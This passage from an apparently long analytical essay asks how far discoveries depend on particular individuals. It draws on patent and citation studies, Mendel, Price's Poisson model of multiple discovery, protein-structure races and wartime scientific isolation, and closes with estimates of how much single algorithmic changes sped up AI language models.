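Even when an inventor is replaceable, the replacement may notice different problems. *Who Do We Invent For?* (Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson, 2021) used software to identify the subjects of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. A patent by a team of women was 35% more likely to concern women's health than one by a team of men. The difference persisted over the decades and within particular areas of research, so it isn't only because women are more likely to become, say, gynaecologists.

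In *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, Elias Einiö, Josh Feng and Xavier Jaravel linked American and Finnish data on innovators to data on the people who buy their products. They found that innovators tended to make things for customers like themselves in gender, age and social background. Since people from richer families are more likely to become inventors, a society may end up with too few inventions for everyone else.

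Profit alone can't explain these results, because women's health is a large market and a man could make as much money from it as a woman. Incentives can only direct inventors towards opportunities that somebody has noticed. The most likely explanation is that people find it easier to think of solutions to problems that they or their friends have had.

The influence of any single inventor is still small. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patents by men (an invented figure) were on women's health, so that 135 of every 1,000 by women were. If one woman with a single patent gives up and a man takes her place, the expected loss is 0.035 of a patent on women's health. The loss is large when a profession excludes women for thirty years, and Koning and colleagues estimate that thousands of inventions are missing for this reason. Universities and employers can therefore influence what people invent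 through whom they admit or hire, even if they never choose a research topic.

These comparisons cover only people who became inventors, so the estimate of missing inventions is rather uncertain. The women who would have become inventors in a more equal profession may not have shared the interests of the relatively few who did.

### Bicycles and power stations

Sociologists and historians have made a similar argument about users. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker treat the form of a technology as the result of negotiation between groups that want different things from it. Their main example is the bicycle.

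The standard bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed to a very large front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a wheel 1.5 metres across carried the rider about 4.7 metres. This made the bicycle fast, but the rider sat high above the ground and could easily fall over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed the danger, while women and older men considered the machine unsafe. Pinch and Bijker say there were in effect two different machines, because the groups disagreed about what counted as a fault.

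A chain solved the problem of height, because if it turns the rear wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a wheel half as large carries the rider just as far. But small wheels shook more on rough roads, and in 1888 John Boyd Dunlop introduced an air-filled tyre to reduce the shaking. Racing cyclists, who didn't mind being shaken, thought the tyre was ridiculous until people using it began to win races. They then saw it as a way to go faster, and accepted the low bicycle as well. Pinch and Bijker date the whole process from 1879 to 1898.

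The story is good evidence that engineers don't always know in advance which design is best, but weaker evidence that the outcome could have been different. The low bicycle was safer and, with air tyres, also faster, so the high one seems very unlikely to have survived for long, whichever groups had been involved. Also, the influence in this account came from groups of cyclists, and any one cyclist was as replaceable as an ordinary adopter in Arthur's model.

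The historian Thomas Hughes gives individuals more prominence. *Networks of Power* (1983) describes how Thomas Edison and others built electricity supply systems between 1880 and 1930. Several people invented electric lamps, including Joseph Swan in Britain at nearly the same time as Edison. Edison, however, designed the lamp, the generator and the wiring together, and started from the price of copper. He looked for a lamp with a high electrical resistance because it could give the same light with half the current if the voltage doubled. The energy lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so at half the current a wire with a quarter of the copper loses no more energy.

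The lamp was therefore a multiple discovery, but the complete system was much less clearly one. Edison's lead didn't last in every respect. He supplied direct current and fought hard against alternating current, which could travel much further at high voltage, and he lost. His head start and fame weren't enough to keep an inferior method of transmission in use.

Hughes also compared Chicago with London. By the First World War, Samuel Insull, a former secretary of Edison's, had brought Chicago's electricity supply under one company with a few very large power stations. London had 65 electricity undertakings, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. Hughes attributed much of the difference to politics rather than to Insull, since Parliament and London's many local authorities had resisted large private monopolies. Insull would probably have built something much smaller in London.

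### Discoveries nobody else was close to

The most direct way to show that individuals matter would be to find singular discoveries. The usual candidates are famous achievements such as Einstein's theories of relativity and Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, but many look less singular on inspection.

Einstein wrote that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905", because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. General relativity, his theory of gravity, is a better candidate for a discovery that depended on him. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at closely related equations in November 1915, but only after Einstein had spent a week that summer explaining his approach in Hilbert's department. Hilbert's speed shows that the catch-up lag was very short, but we can't infer the lead time from it, since we don't know when Hilbert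 would have taken up the problem if Einstein had never worked on it.

As with Edison's system, several people discovered parts of Shannon's information theory, but apparently only he discovered the whole. In 1948 he published a formula for the greatest rate at which a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, can carry information. Several engineers, including William Tuller in the United States and Jacques Laplume in France, published very similar formulas the same year. They did not have Shannon's proof that a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below that limit, or the general theory around it.

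A second discoverer doesn't always make the first replaceable, either. Alfred Russel Wallace thought of evolution by natural selection independently of Charles Darwin. But the historian Peter Bowler argues in *Darwin Deleted* (2013) that, without Darwin, biologists would have accepted evolution but explained it in other ways first, and accepted natural selection only decades later. Wallace had worked out the idea in less detail, had less evidence and attracted less attention. Bowler's account is necessarily speculative, but it has some support in the fact that many biologists in the late nineteenth century preferred other mechanisms even after Darwin published his book.

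As Merton pointed out, researchers tend to stop working on a problem once someone else publishes the answer, so a lack of known rivals is weak evidence that nobody else would have found it. Cases where the discoverer kept his methods secret might seem to be a better test, because rivals still had to work things out for themselves. In the 1670s, the Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria and other microorganisms with tiny lenses he made himself, and he never revealed his best methods. Robert Hooke managed to see microorganisms too in 1677, about a year after Leeuwenhoek described his "little animals" to the Royal Society in London, although people often say Leeuwenhoek's lead lasted for many decades. Hooke had owned good microscopes for more than ten years by then, but apparently hadn't thought of looking for living things in water where pepper had been soaking. Leeuwenhoek's lead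 probably owed as much to his curiosity about what to look at as to his lenses.

The stethoscope is perhaps a stronger case, because it took so little to make. In 1816 the French doctor René Laennec rolled up some paper to listen to a young woman's heart, because he thought it improper to put his ear to her chest. Physicians had listened to chests since antiquity and could have used a tube at any time. But doctors in the Paris hospitals had only recently begun to compare what they heard in living patients with what they found in autopsies. This gave them a new reason to want clearer sounds, so the stethoscope may have become worth inventing only a few decades before Laennec made one.

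The clearest evidence that someone was far ahead comes from discoveries that other people ignored. An ignored result neither helps nor discourages anyone else, so the time until the next independent discovery roughly equals the lead. But such discoveries have usually changed very little, so the cases in which we can be surest that someone was far ahead are often those in which it mattered least.

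### Mendel

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno, Czech Republic), is the best test case. In one experiment, he crossed peas that always had round seeds with peas that always had wrinkled ones. All the offspring had round seeds. When he let those plants fertilise themselves, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

Mendel's explanation, in modern terms, is that each plant has two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one of them at random. A plant with one copy of each kind has round seeds. When two such plants breed, the chance that a seed receives the wrinkled factor from both is ½ × ½, or a quarter, which gives three round seeds for every wrinkled one. If this is right, a third of the round seeds should have two round factors and grow into plants that produce only round seeds. Mendel checked this by growing 565 plants from round seeds, and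 193 of them (34%) produced only round seeds.

Mendel's pea experiments needed no new equipment. Farmers had bred peas for thousands of years, and the arithmetic is simple. Still, few people noticed his results after he presented them in 1865. The botanist Carl Nägeli, one of the few experts who wrote back, encouraged him to work on hawkweed. That was bad luck, because hawkweed mostly produces seeds without fertilisation, so its offspring copy the mother and don't show Mendel's ratios.

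Hugo de Vries in the Netherlands, Carl Correns in Germany and Erich von Tschermak in Austria published their rediscoveries of Mendel's laws of heredity within a few months of one another in 1900. Mendel's lead of about 35 years is one of the longest documented in modern science. But his paper had hardly any influence on research until the rediscovery, and biologists would probably have had the laws soon after 1900 even without him.

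Mendel's case is evidence for both sides. He was decades ahead of everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discoveries arrive promptly once they are possible. His case also shows that being ahead isn't enough to change the course of a science. By 1900 biologists had seen chromosomes divide and were arguing about whether species change gradually or in jumps, so they had a use for his ratios that earlier biologists had lacked.

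Historians have complicated this story in two ways. Some doubt that the rediscoveries were fully independent. De Vries may have read Mendel before he settled on his interpretation, and it isn't clear that Tschermak understood the laws at the time. De Vries had published before Correns, which gave Correns a motive for emphasising that Mendel had preceded them both. If Mendel's paper helped the rediscoverers make sense of their own results, it had more influence in 1900 than is usually thought, although it may have brought genetics forward by only a few years. Other historians, following Robert Olby, question whether Mendel was looking for general laws of heredity, since he described his work as a study of hybrids. On that view, he was less far ahead than he seems, because his readers in 1900 applied his results to a question he hadn't quite asked.

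The dispute that followed may be better evidence that individuals matter. The Cambridge biologist William Bateson became Mendel's leading champion in Britain. His main opponent, the Oxford zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, pointed out that real peas come in every degree between round and wrinkled, and argued that the effect of an inherited factor depends on the rest of the organism and on its surroundings. Weldon died of pneumonia in 1906, at 46, while writing a book on inheritance, and Bateson's side won the debate.

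In *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), the historian Gregory Radick argues that this victory was not inevitable, and that if Weldon had finished his book, biologists might from the beginning have thought of genes as one influence among many. They would presumably still have discovered chromosomes and DNA, but they might have studied different things first and taught the subject differently. Radick and his colleagues tried out such a course on students at the University of Leeds. By the end, the students believed less strongly that genes determine what people are like, while students on a conventional course had hardly changed their minds. The experiment shows that a Weldonian genetics can be taught today. It does not show that biologists in 1906 would have preferred it to Bateson's much simpler version, and simplicity was a considerable advantage for people trying to found a new science.

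## How often, and how soon, someone else makes the same discovery

Mendel was about 35 years ahead of his rediscoverers, while Hall and Héroult found their aluminium process in the same year. These two cases don't show which lead time is typical, and this is the first point on which the rival views make different predictions. If the inevitability thesis is right, nearly every important discovery should have had a second discoverer close behind the first, but if particular people change what the world discovers, many should have had none.

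Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how often discoveries are made more than once, because they leave out the ones that only one person made. Ogburn and Thomas found 148 cases, which would be about half of all discoveries of similar importance in the same period if there were 300, but about 1% if there were 15,000. A longer list mainly reflects a longer search. Merton later collected 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton collected 1,434, which Li and colleagues say took him a decade.

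### Apples and blindfolded men

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price showed that multiples can be common even if nothing is inevitable. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up and grasp one at random. Some apples end up with several hands on them and others with none. If apples are possible discoveries and μ is the average number of hands per apple, the chance that exactly k people make a given discovery is approximately

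P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events coincide. Its mean, μ, is 1 here, and Price compared the result with Merton's list.

| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Cases on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
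| 6 or more | Under 1 | 11 |

In the model, about 26% of possible discoveries are made by more than one person, which fits the list well, but 37% are never made. Simonton developed the model further in the late 1970s.

For 99% of possible discoveries to happen, μ would have to be about 4.6. Quadruple discoveries would then be nearly twice as common as double ones, whereas Merton's list has more than ten doubles for every quadruple. A believer in inevitability can reasonably answer, as Merton did, that publication stops the third and fourth discoverers before they finish. But then the pattern on the list can't be evidence for inevitability either.

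Price's model also assumes that every apple is equally easy to reach, but Merton's list suggests otherwise. In a Poisson distribution, three times the number of triples divided by the number of doubles gives μ, and so does four times the number of quadruples divided by the number of triples. On Merton's list, the first calculation gives 0.85 and the second 1.3. The corresponding calculations give 1.8 for groups of five and 8 for groups of six, of which there were eight. The last figures rest on very few cases, but the steady rise suggests that some problems attracted far more people than others. If so, there may also be many discoveries that hardly anyone was near, and the model's estimate of 368 single discoveries could be much too low.

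### Counting rivals

A better approach is to take a whole population of research projects and count how many had a rival. For *Competition in Science* (1974), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. More than 60% said someone else had published a result of theirs first at least once in their careers, and about a third worried it would happen to their current work.

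In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points to a less famous answer from the same survey. Of the 1,947 respondents, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. At that rate, a scientist who completes about 39 projects has a 63% chance of being beaten at least once (1 − 0.975³⁹), which is consistent with the career figure.

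Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same result. Proteins allow a more objective test, because two teams can work out the same protein's shape separately and their results can be compared. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these shapes. Journals require biologists to deposit a structure in the archive before publication, but it stays confidential until release, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits the same or a very similar protein during that time, that team must have finished without seeing the first team's structure.

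A team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of two joined proteins in an archive on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University deposited an almost identical structure a week later, although it had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team. The archive released the Irvine structure in June and the Leiden one in August. Without the Irvine team, the world would have had the structure about two months later. This is one of the few situations in which a lead time can be observed almost directly.

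Hill and Stein found 1,611 races to determine the same structure between 1999 and 2017, involving just under 5% of the 67,297 projects in their data. They estimate that once a team has deposited its structure, the chance that a rival releases first is 2.9%. The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey guessed 27% on average, but the question described a very promising project, for which the real chance is about 8%.

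Clancy collects several other counts, which use different definitions and differ enormously.

| Population | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1966 | Projects that somebody else published first | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Teams that lost a race after depositing | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Lasting new terms that two or more papers introduced in the same year | 5.6% |
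| Biomedical papers in the PubMed database | Pairs that later papers habitually cite together | About 0.04% |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Official disputes over who invented first | About 0.02% |

The figure for evolutionary medicine, from a study by Deryc Painter and colleagues, is probably too high because one author may have used the same new term in two papers. The last two figures are almost certainly too low. Michaël Bikard searched PubMed for papers that others repeatedly cite inside the same brackets, reasoning that such papers report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, but his method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of several papers citing them is available. As Hill and Stein point out, it also misses a discovery whose second paper attracted little attention or never appeared.

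The patent figure is based on an unusual American rule that, until 2013, gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied earlier. When two applications claimed the same invention, the Patent Office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected 1,329 interference decisions, which Clancy compares with the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years. Most inventors who discover that somebody else has patented their idea presumably never apply, so these decisions don't include them.

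Rejected applications give a higher figure. About 14% of a large sample of US patents from 1999 to 2007 later led the Patent Office to reject someone else's application, at least initially, for lack of novelty. Many of these applications overlapped only partly with the earlier patent and succeeded after changes. Clancy estimates that at most about 8% of patented inventions were truly reinvented within a decade, and even some of those later inventors may have known about the original and tried to work around it.

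Two inventors can also have the same idea because they have talked to each other. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, used attendance lists from 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010 to study the engineers who developed mobile phone standards. Inventors from different companies were up to about five times as likely to produce similar inventions if they had met in person. People who work on the same problem also tend to go to the same meetings, so this may overstate the effect of talking. But when a conversation did give both engineers the idea, the second isn't a true backup for the first, because the conversation wouldn't have happened without the first.

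### How long the world would wait

These rates describe rivals working at the same time. A researcher's influence depends on whether someone else would eventually have made the discovery, and how soon. Clancy roughly estimates this by assuming that an unpublished idea has the same chance, p, of being found each year, so the chance that it is still unfound after 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰.

| Yearly chance that somebody finds it | Still unfound after 5 years | Still unfound after 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
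|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 693 |
| 0.8% (the patent estimate) | 96% | 85% | 86 |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 7 |

Clancy reads the studies of papers as implying a 2–3% chance per year that someone else makes the same discovery. At that rate, an idea that its discoverer abandons is more likely than not to still be missing 20 years later. If research takes two years from start to publication, and the 2–3% covers each two-year period instead of each year, the chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years rises to 74–82%.

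The conversion to a yearly rate could also understate the risk, because Hill and Stein's 2.9% covers only the few months between deposit and release. If that period averages four months and the risk is constant, the yearly chance is about 8.5%, and the chance that a structure stays unknown for 20 years falls to 17%. The risk is probably not constant, because several teams may start on a protein at the same time when a new technique makes it feasible. Still, a constant yearly chance of 2–3% looks too low for protein structures, so the 54–67% is only a rough illustration.

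Clancy doubts that the chance of rediscovery stays the same over time. Related discoveries may make a missing idea easier to find, or researchers may lose interest in the subject. If a 2% annual chance doubled every five years, only about 20% of ideas would still be unfound after 20 years, instead of 67%. The calculation therefore depends heavily on how the chance changes over time, which none of these studies measured.

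### Discoveries that people can see coming

An average over all papers is also a poor guide to the few that matter most. If one idea in 20 had a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery and the others had 2%, the average would be 2.4%, close to the measured rates, even though the one in 20 would have plenty of other potential discoverers.

Hill and Stein found evidence that promising problems attract more people. In a companion study, they predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what biologists knew before starting work. Teams competed much more often over proteins with high predicted citations, and the most popular group of similar proteins had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In the published study, papers from races averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. The chance of losing a race was 8.1% instead of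 2.9% when one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser was still early in the publication process.

Competition also reduces lead times by making people hurry. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, teams working on the most competitive proteins deposited their structures two months faster than teams working on less important ones. This is consistent with Hagstrom's survey, in which highly cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, and with the patent data, in which valuable patents were more likely to block a later application.

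Clancy concludes that an idea has many potential discoverers if people can see in advance that it will be important, and few if its importance becomes clear only later, because hardly anyone is trying to find it. His 10% figure for important ideas is a supposition, but the contrast seems well supported. Hardly anyone was looking for Mendel's laws in 1865, but by 1900 their importance could be seen in advance, so they had many potential discoverers.

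Something similar happened in mathematics in 1979, when Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018), Camille Jordan had published most of it in 1870. Mathematicians overlooked Jordan's version for about a century, possibly because they had little use for the theorem until they were close to classifying the basic building blocks of all finite groups, around the time O'Nan and Scott proved it.

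Whitty also suggests that a new idea can allow many people to make progress on a problem. In 2005 three mathematicians made a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers, and in 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently went much further. Very specialised methods make simultaneous discovery less likely. In 1998 a doctoral student, Tom Fowler, proved a conjecture about colouring networks that two sets of mathematicians had independently proposed in the 1970s. His proof was long and depended on techniques that only a small, closely connected group had mastered, so Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof was very unlikely. Even when many people can see that a question is worth answering, the person who answers it is hard to replace if few others have the necessary skills.

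The losers of a race may also change direction. Hill and Stein looked at teams that had collected their data but hadn't yet deposited a structure when a rival's appeared. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after depositing. They tended to add more structures to their papers and to write more about what the protein does. They also used the winner's structure to help work out their own. Without the winner, the losers would probably have published the basic structure and left some of this other work undone, so the winner also influenced what the losers did next.

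### Do breakthroughs come in groups?

Li and colleagues approach the most important discoveries directly. They conclude from more than 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020 that breakthroughs are usually multiple, and therefore inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. To find breakthroughs, they used the disruption index, which measures how far later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it was based on:

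D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ)/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If 120 later papers cite a new paper alone, 30 cite it together with its references, and 150 cite only the references, D is (120 − 30)/300, or 0.3. If 5,000 cited only the references, D would be less than 0.02. To score high, a paper therefore usually has to be cited by more later papers than its own most-cited reference is.

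They selected 12,564 papers with a D above 0.2 and at least 100 citations. They counted papers with the same most-cited reference as one multiple discovery, on the theory that those papers had all replaced the same earlier solution. The group sizes had a long tail, with very large groups much more common than a Poisson distribution would predict. The lists compiled by Merton and Simonton had long tails too, as did the protein races.

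The long tail fits the idea that problems differ greatly in how many people they attract, and it counts against Price's assumption that all discoveries are equally reachable. But it doesn't show that most breakthroughs are multiples, because a distribution can have a long tail even if 95% of discoveries have a single discoverer. Merton's and Simonton's lists contain only multiples, so they can't show what share of all discoveries had more than one discoverer.

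Two papers that replace the same earlier paper may not contain the same discovery. Li and colleagues defend treating them as the same discovery by showing that highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% if fields were random. But they divide all of science into only 292 fields, so two papers in molecular biology could be about quite different things. And 38% of the time, the paper and its most-cited reference are in different fields.

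Li and colleagues give the example of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, whom they describe as reformulating Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Those theorems showed that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Church and Turing proved a different but related result in 1936, when each independently showed that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every statement of formal logic, whether it is provable. The two did make the same discovery, but neither made Gödel's theorems obsolete.

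Church and Turing used very different methods. Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions, while Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing also showed that a single machine of this kind could imitate all the others, which fits a general-purpose computer much more naturally than Church's notation does. Without Turing, mathematicians would have had the same theorem in the same year, but they might have thought about computation differently for some time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that we could have lived in a world where Church's framework dominated. Their example is therefore much stronger evidence that the theorem was inevitable than that the form it took was.

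Their other example is the structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. That independence is doubtful, because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model. Franklin was probably close to the structure herself, so Watson and Crick may well have been replaceable. But without her, they would have lacked some of their best evidence.

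Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that the index can also drop sharply just because one discoverer cites the other. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and cited each other's papers. Anyone who later cited both papers was therefore citing a paper together with one of its references, which raised Nⱼ. One paper's score fell from 0.80 to −0.64 and the other's from 0.085 to −0.11. The score of Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles acquire mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 because he cited a paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the same idea. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore exclude some of the best-known multiples in modern physics.

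Different versions of the calculation can also give the same paper different scores. Li and colleagues give Turing's paper 0.22, barely above their threshold, while *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) gives it 0.71.

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement that places papers close together if later researchers use them in similar ways. They looked for the closest pairs published in the same year in American Physical Society journals, then checked the 80 papers in those pairs with more than 300 citations. They confirmed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of these came from the same authors splitting their findings between two papers, so only 34 of the 80 were independent. The method is good at finding candidates to check by hand, but it can't show how common simultaneous discoveries are, because it picks out papers that already look like them.

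### Science divided by war

Publication normally stops rivals from pursuing the same discovery, so the best evidence should come from periods when researchers couldn't read one another's work. The First World War split science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists from opposing sides largely stopped meeting at international conferences until well after the war. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found in a 2018 paper, which Clancy describes, that the share of citations going to work from the other side fell by 85%.

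They compared the titles of papers from the two camps, after translating them into English and reducing the words to their stems. For each paper, they measured how similar its title was to the five closest titles from its own side and the five closest from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to work from Germany and its allies as to other American work. During the war, the similarity to enemy papers fell every year. It stopped falling after the war, but the two sides' work didn't fully converge again.

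The two groups started with the same knowledge but began to diverge almost at once, which is evidence that researchers follow the particular papers they read. If discoveries came mainly from the general state of knowledge, the groups should have stayed similar for at least a few years. But the war also gave each country its own urgent problems and shortages, which could have changed what its scientists studied even if every journal had arrived on time. Paper titles are also a crude measure of divergence, since two groups can make the same discovery and describe it in different words. The study shows that the direction of research changed, but not how many discoveries one side made and the other missed.

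### Mathematics on two sides of the Iron Curtain

Soviet and American mathematicians were partly separated for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that the two countries had specialised in different subjects. From the 1930s, Andrei Kolmogorov built a Moscow school that was especially strong in probability, and his student Vladimir Arnold helped found a new branch of geometry. Americans did much less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

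Whitty, by contrast, gives examples of results that more than one person found. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved that a certain puzzle in logic is at least as hard as every problem in a very large class, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all of them. Leonid Levin in Moscow found roughly the same result at about the same time. Ray Solomonoff in the United States had already thought of Kolmogorov's way of measuring the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A theorem about the greatest flow through a network appeared in an American report in 1954 and, in a restricted form, in a doctoral thesis in Bratislava in 1956.

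An older example involves much less contact between the discoverers. Jacob Bernoulli's work on the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers, was published in Switzerland in 1713. Takakazu Seki's work on the same numbers had been published in Japan in 1712. Both publications were posthumous. The sequence is very specific for two such distant traditions to find, and a historical study that Whitty cites considers the discoveries independent.

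These examples again don't tell us how common rediscovery is, because we don't know how many results they were drawn from. Diaconis remembered a problem that Americans hadn't solved, and Whitty was looking for theorems that people had proved twice. The Cold War separation was also incomplete, since some journals crossed the border in translation and both sides had inherited the same mathematics from before the war. If the yearly chance of rediscovery were 2–3%, more than half of the Soviet results that stayed behind the border should still have had no American counterpart after 20 years. Clancy observes that the end of isolation didn't obviously transform the quality of mathematics as a whole, which may mean that Americans already had the most important results, either because they had found them independently or because they had heard about them.

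### Data that would settle the rate

Clancy suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that didn't reach the West and checking how many had a Western counterpart. This would supply the missing denominator, the number of discoveries that could have been duplicated. If nearly all of them had a counterpart within a decade, that would be strong evidence for the inevitability thesis, at least for important mathematics. If half had none after 20 years, that would be strong evidence against it. With 100 papers, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell these cases apart.

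Ranking the Soviet papers by citations since 1990 would favour results that the West lacked, because Western mathematicians who already had a result would go on citing their own version. It would be better to use Soviet citations from before 1990, or to ask specialists to choose the papers without telling them about any Western counterparts. To test Clancy's distinction between foreseeable and unforeseeable importance, they could also note which results people expected to be important at the time. For each match, researchers would have to check whether the Western author could have heard of the Soviet result, and whether the two papers shared a theorem, a method or both.

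Secret research would allow a similar test outside pure mathematics. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method in the United States in 1977, so Cocks was about four years ahead. GCHQ didn't reveal his work until 1997. But people know of this case partly because outsiders did find the method. To estimate how often outsiders repeat secret discoveries, historians would need a list of all the major results in an agency's archive, including those that nobody outside has found.

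## How far single contributions brought AI forward

In AI, researchers can estimate how much each improvement contributed, because they can retrain a language model with the methods of ten years ago and measure how much worse it is. Historians cannot do the same for the typewriter, since they cannot rerun the 1880s with a different design.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of AI performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues sought to explain this estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Either hundreds of small improvements by replaceable people or a few large ones could multiply to that figure.

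### What each improvement was worth

Gundlach and colleagues started with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part of a system and see how much worse it performs. They replaced components of a small modern transformer, such as its method for representing where each word stands in a passage, with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and some made almost no difference.

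They also compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM processes a passage in order and keeps a running summary of it. At this small scale, all the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. The improvements overlap, so crediting each inventor with the full value of their idea counts some of the savings twice.

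Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers hadn't tested, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each set of results:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the model's average error in predicting text, and C is the training compute. The 1.9 is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute reduces that part of the error by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

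This small difference adds up as compute grows. Each time a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase about 24-fold to keep up. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at a high level of error to 29 at a lower one. A transformer with older components in place of its newer ones had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so the improvements since 2017 hardly changed the slope.

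The other change whose value depends on scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's performance improves with its size, its training text and its compute. The researchers advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, found that both should grow by roughly the same factor, about 3.2, a rule named after its model Chinchilla.

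The DeepMind result corrected an earlier rule, which was wrong partly because OpenAI's team derived it from small models, where the mistake had little effect. The correction's practical value depends on how many developers had been following the old rule, and Gundlach and colleagues say this is unclear for many models.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 2023 compute budgets and estimate a total compute saving of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the rebalancing of model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7. Because these factors multiply, they compare the logarithms, by which the two changes account for 88% of the total.

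This calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind it. The largest transformer the researchers trained had 29 million parameters (adjustable connections), while GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion, about 6,000 times as many. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed to the results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of it. There is therefore much stronger evidence that a few changes dominated than there is for the size of the total.

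The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Part of the gap may come from neglect, as with the reactor designs that lost to light water. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues count arithmetic operations rather than hours, so their figures leave out one of the LSTM's disadvantages. An LSTM has to process words in sequence, so it makes poor use of chips that do many calculations at once.

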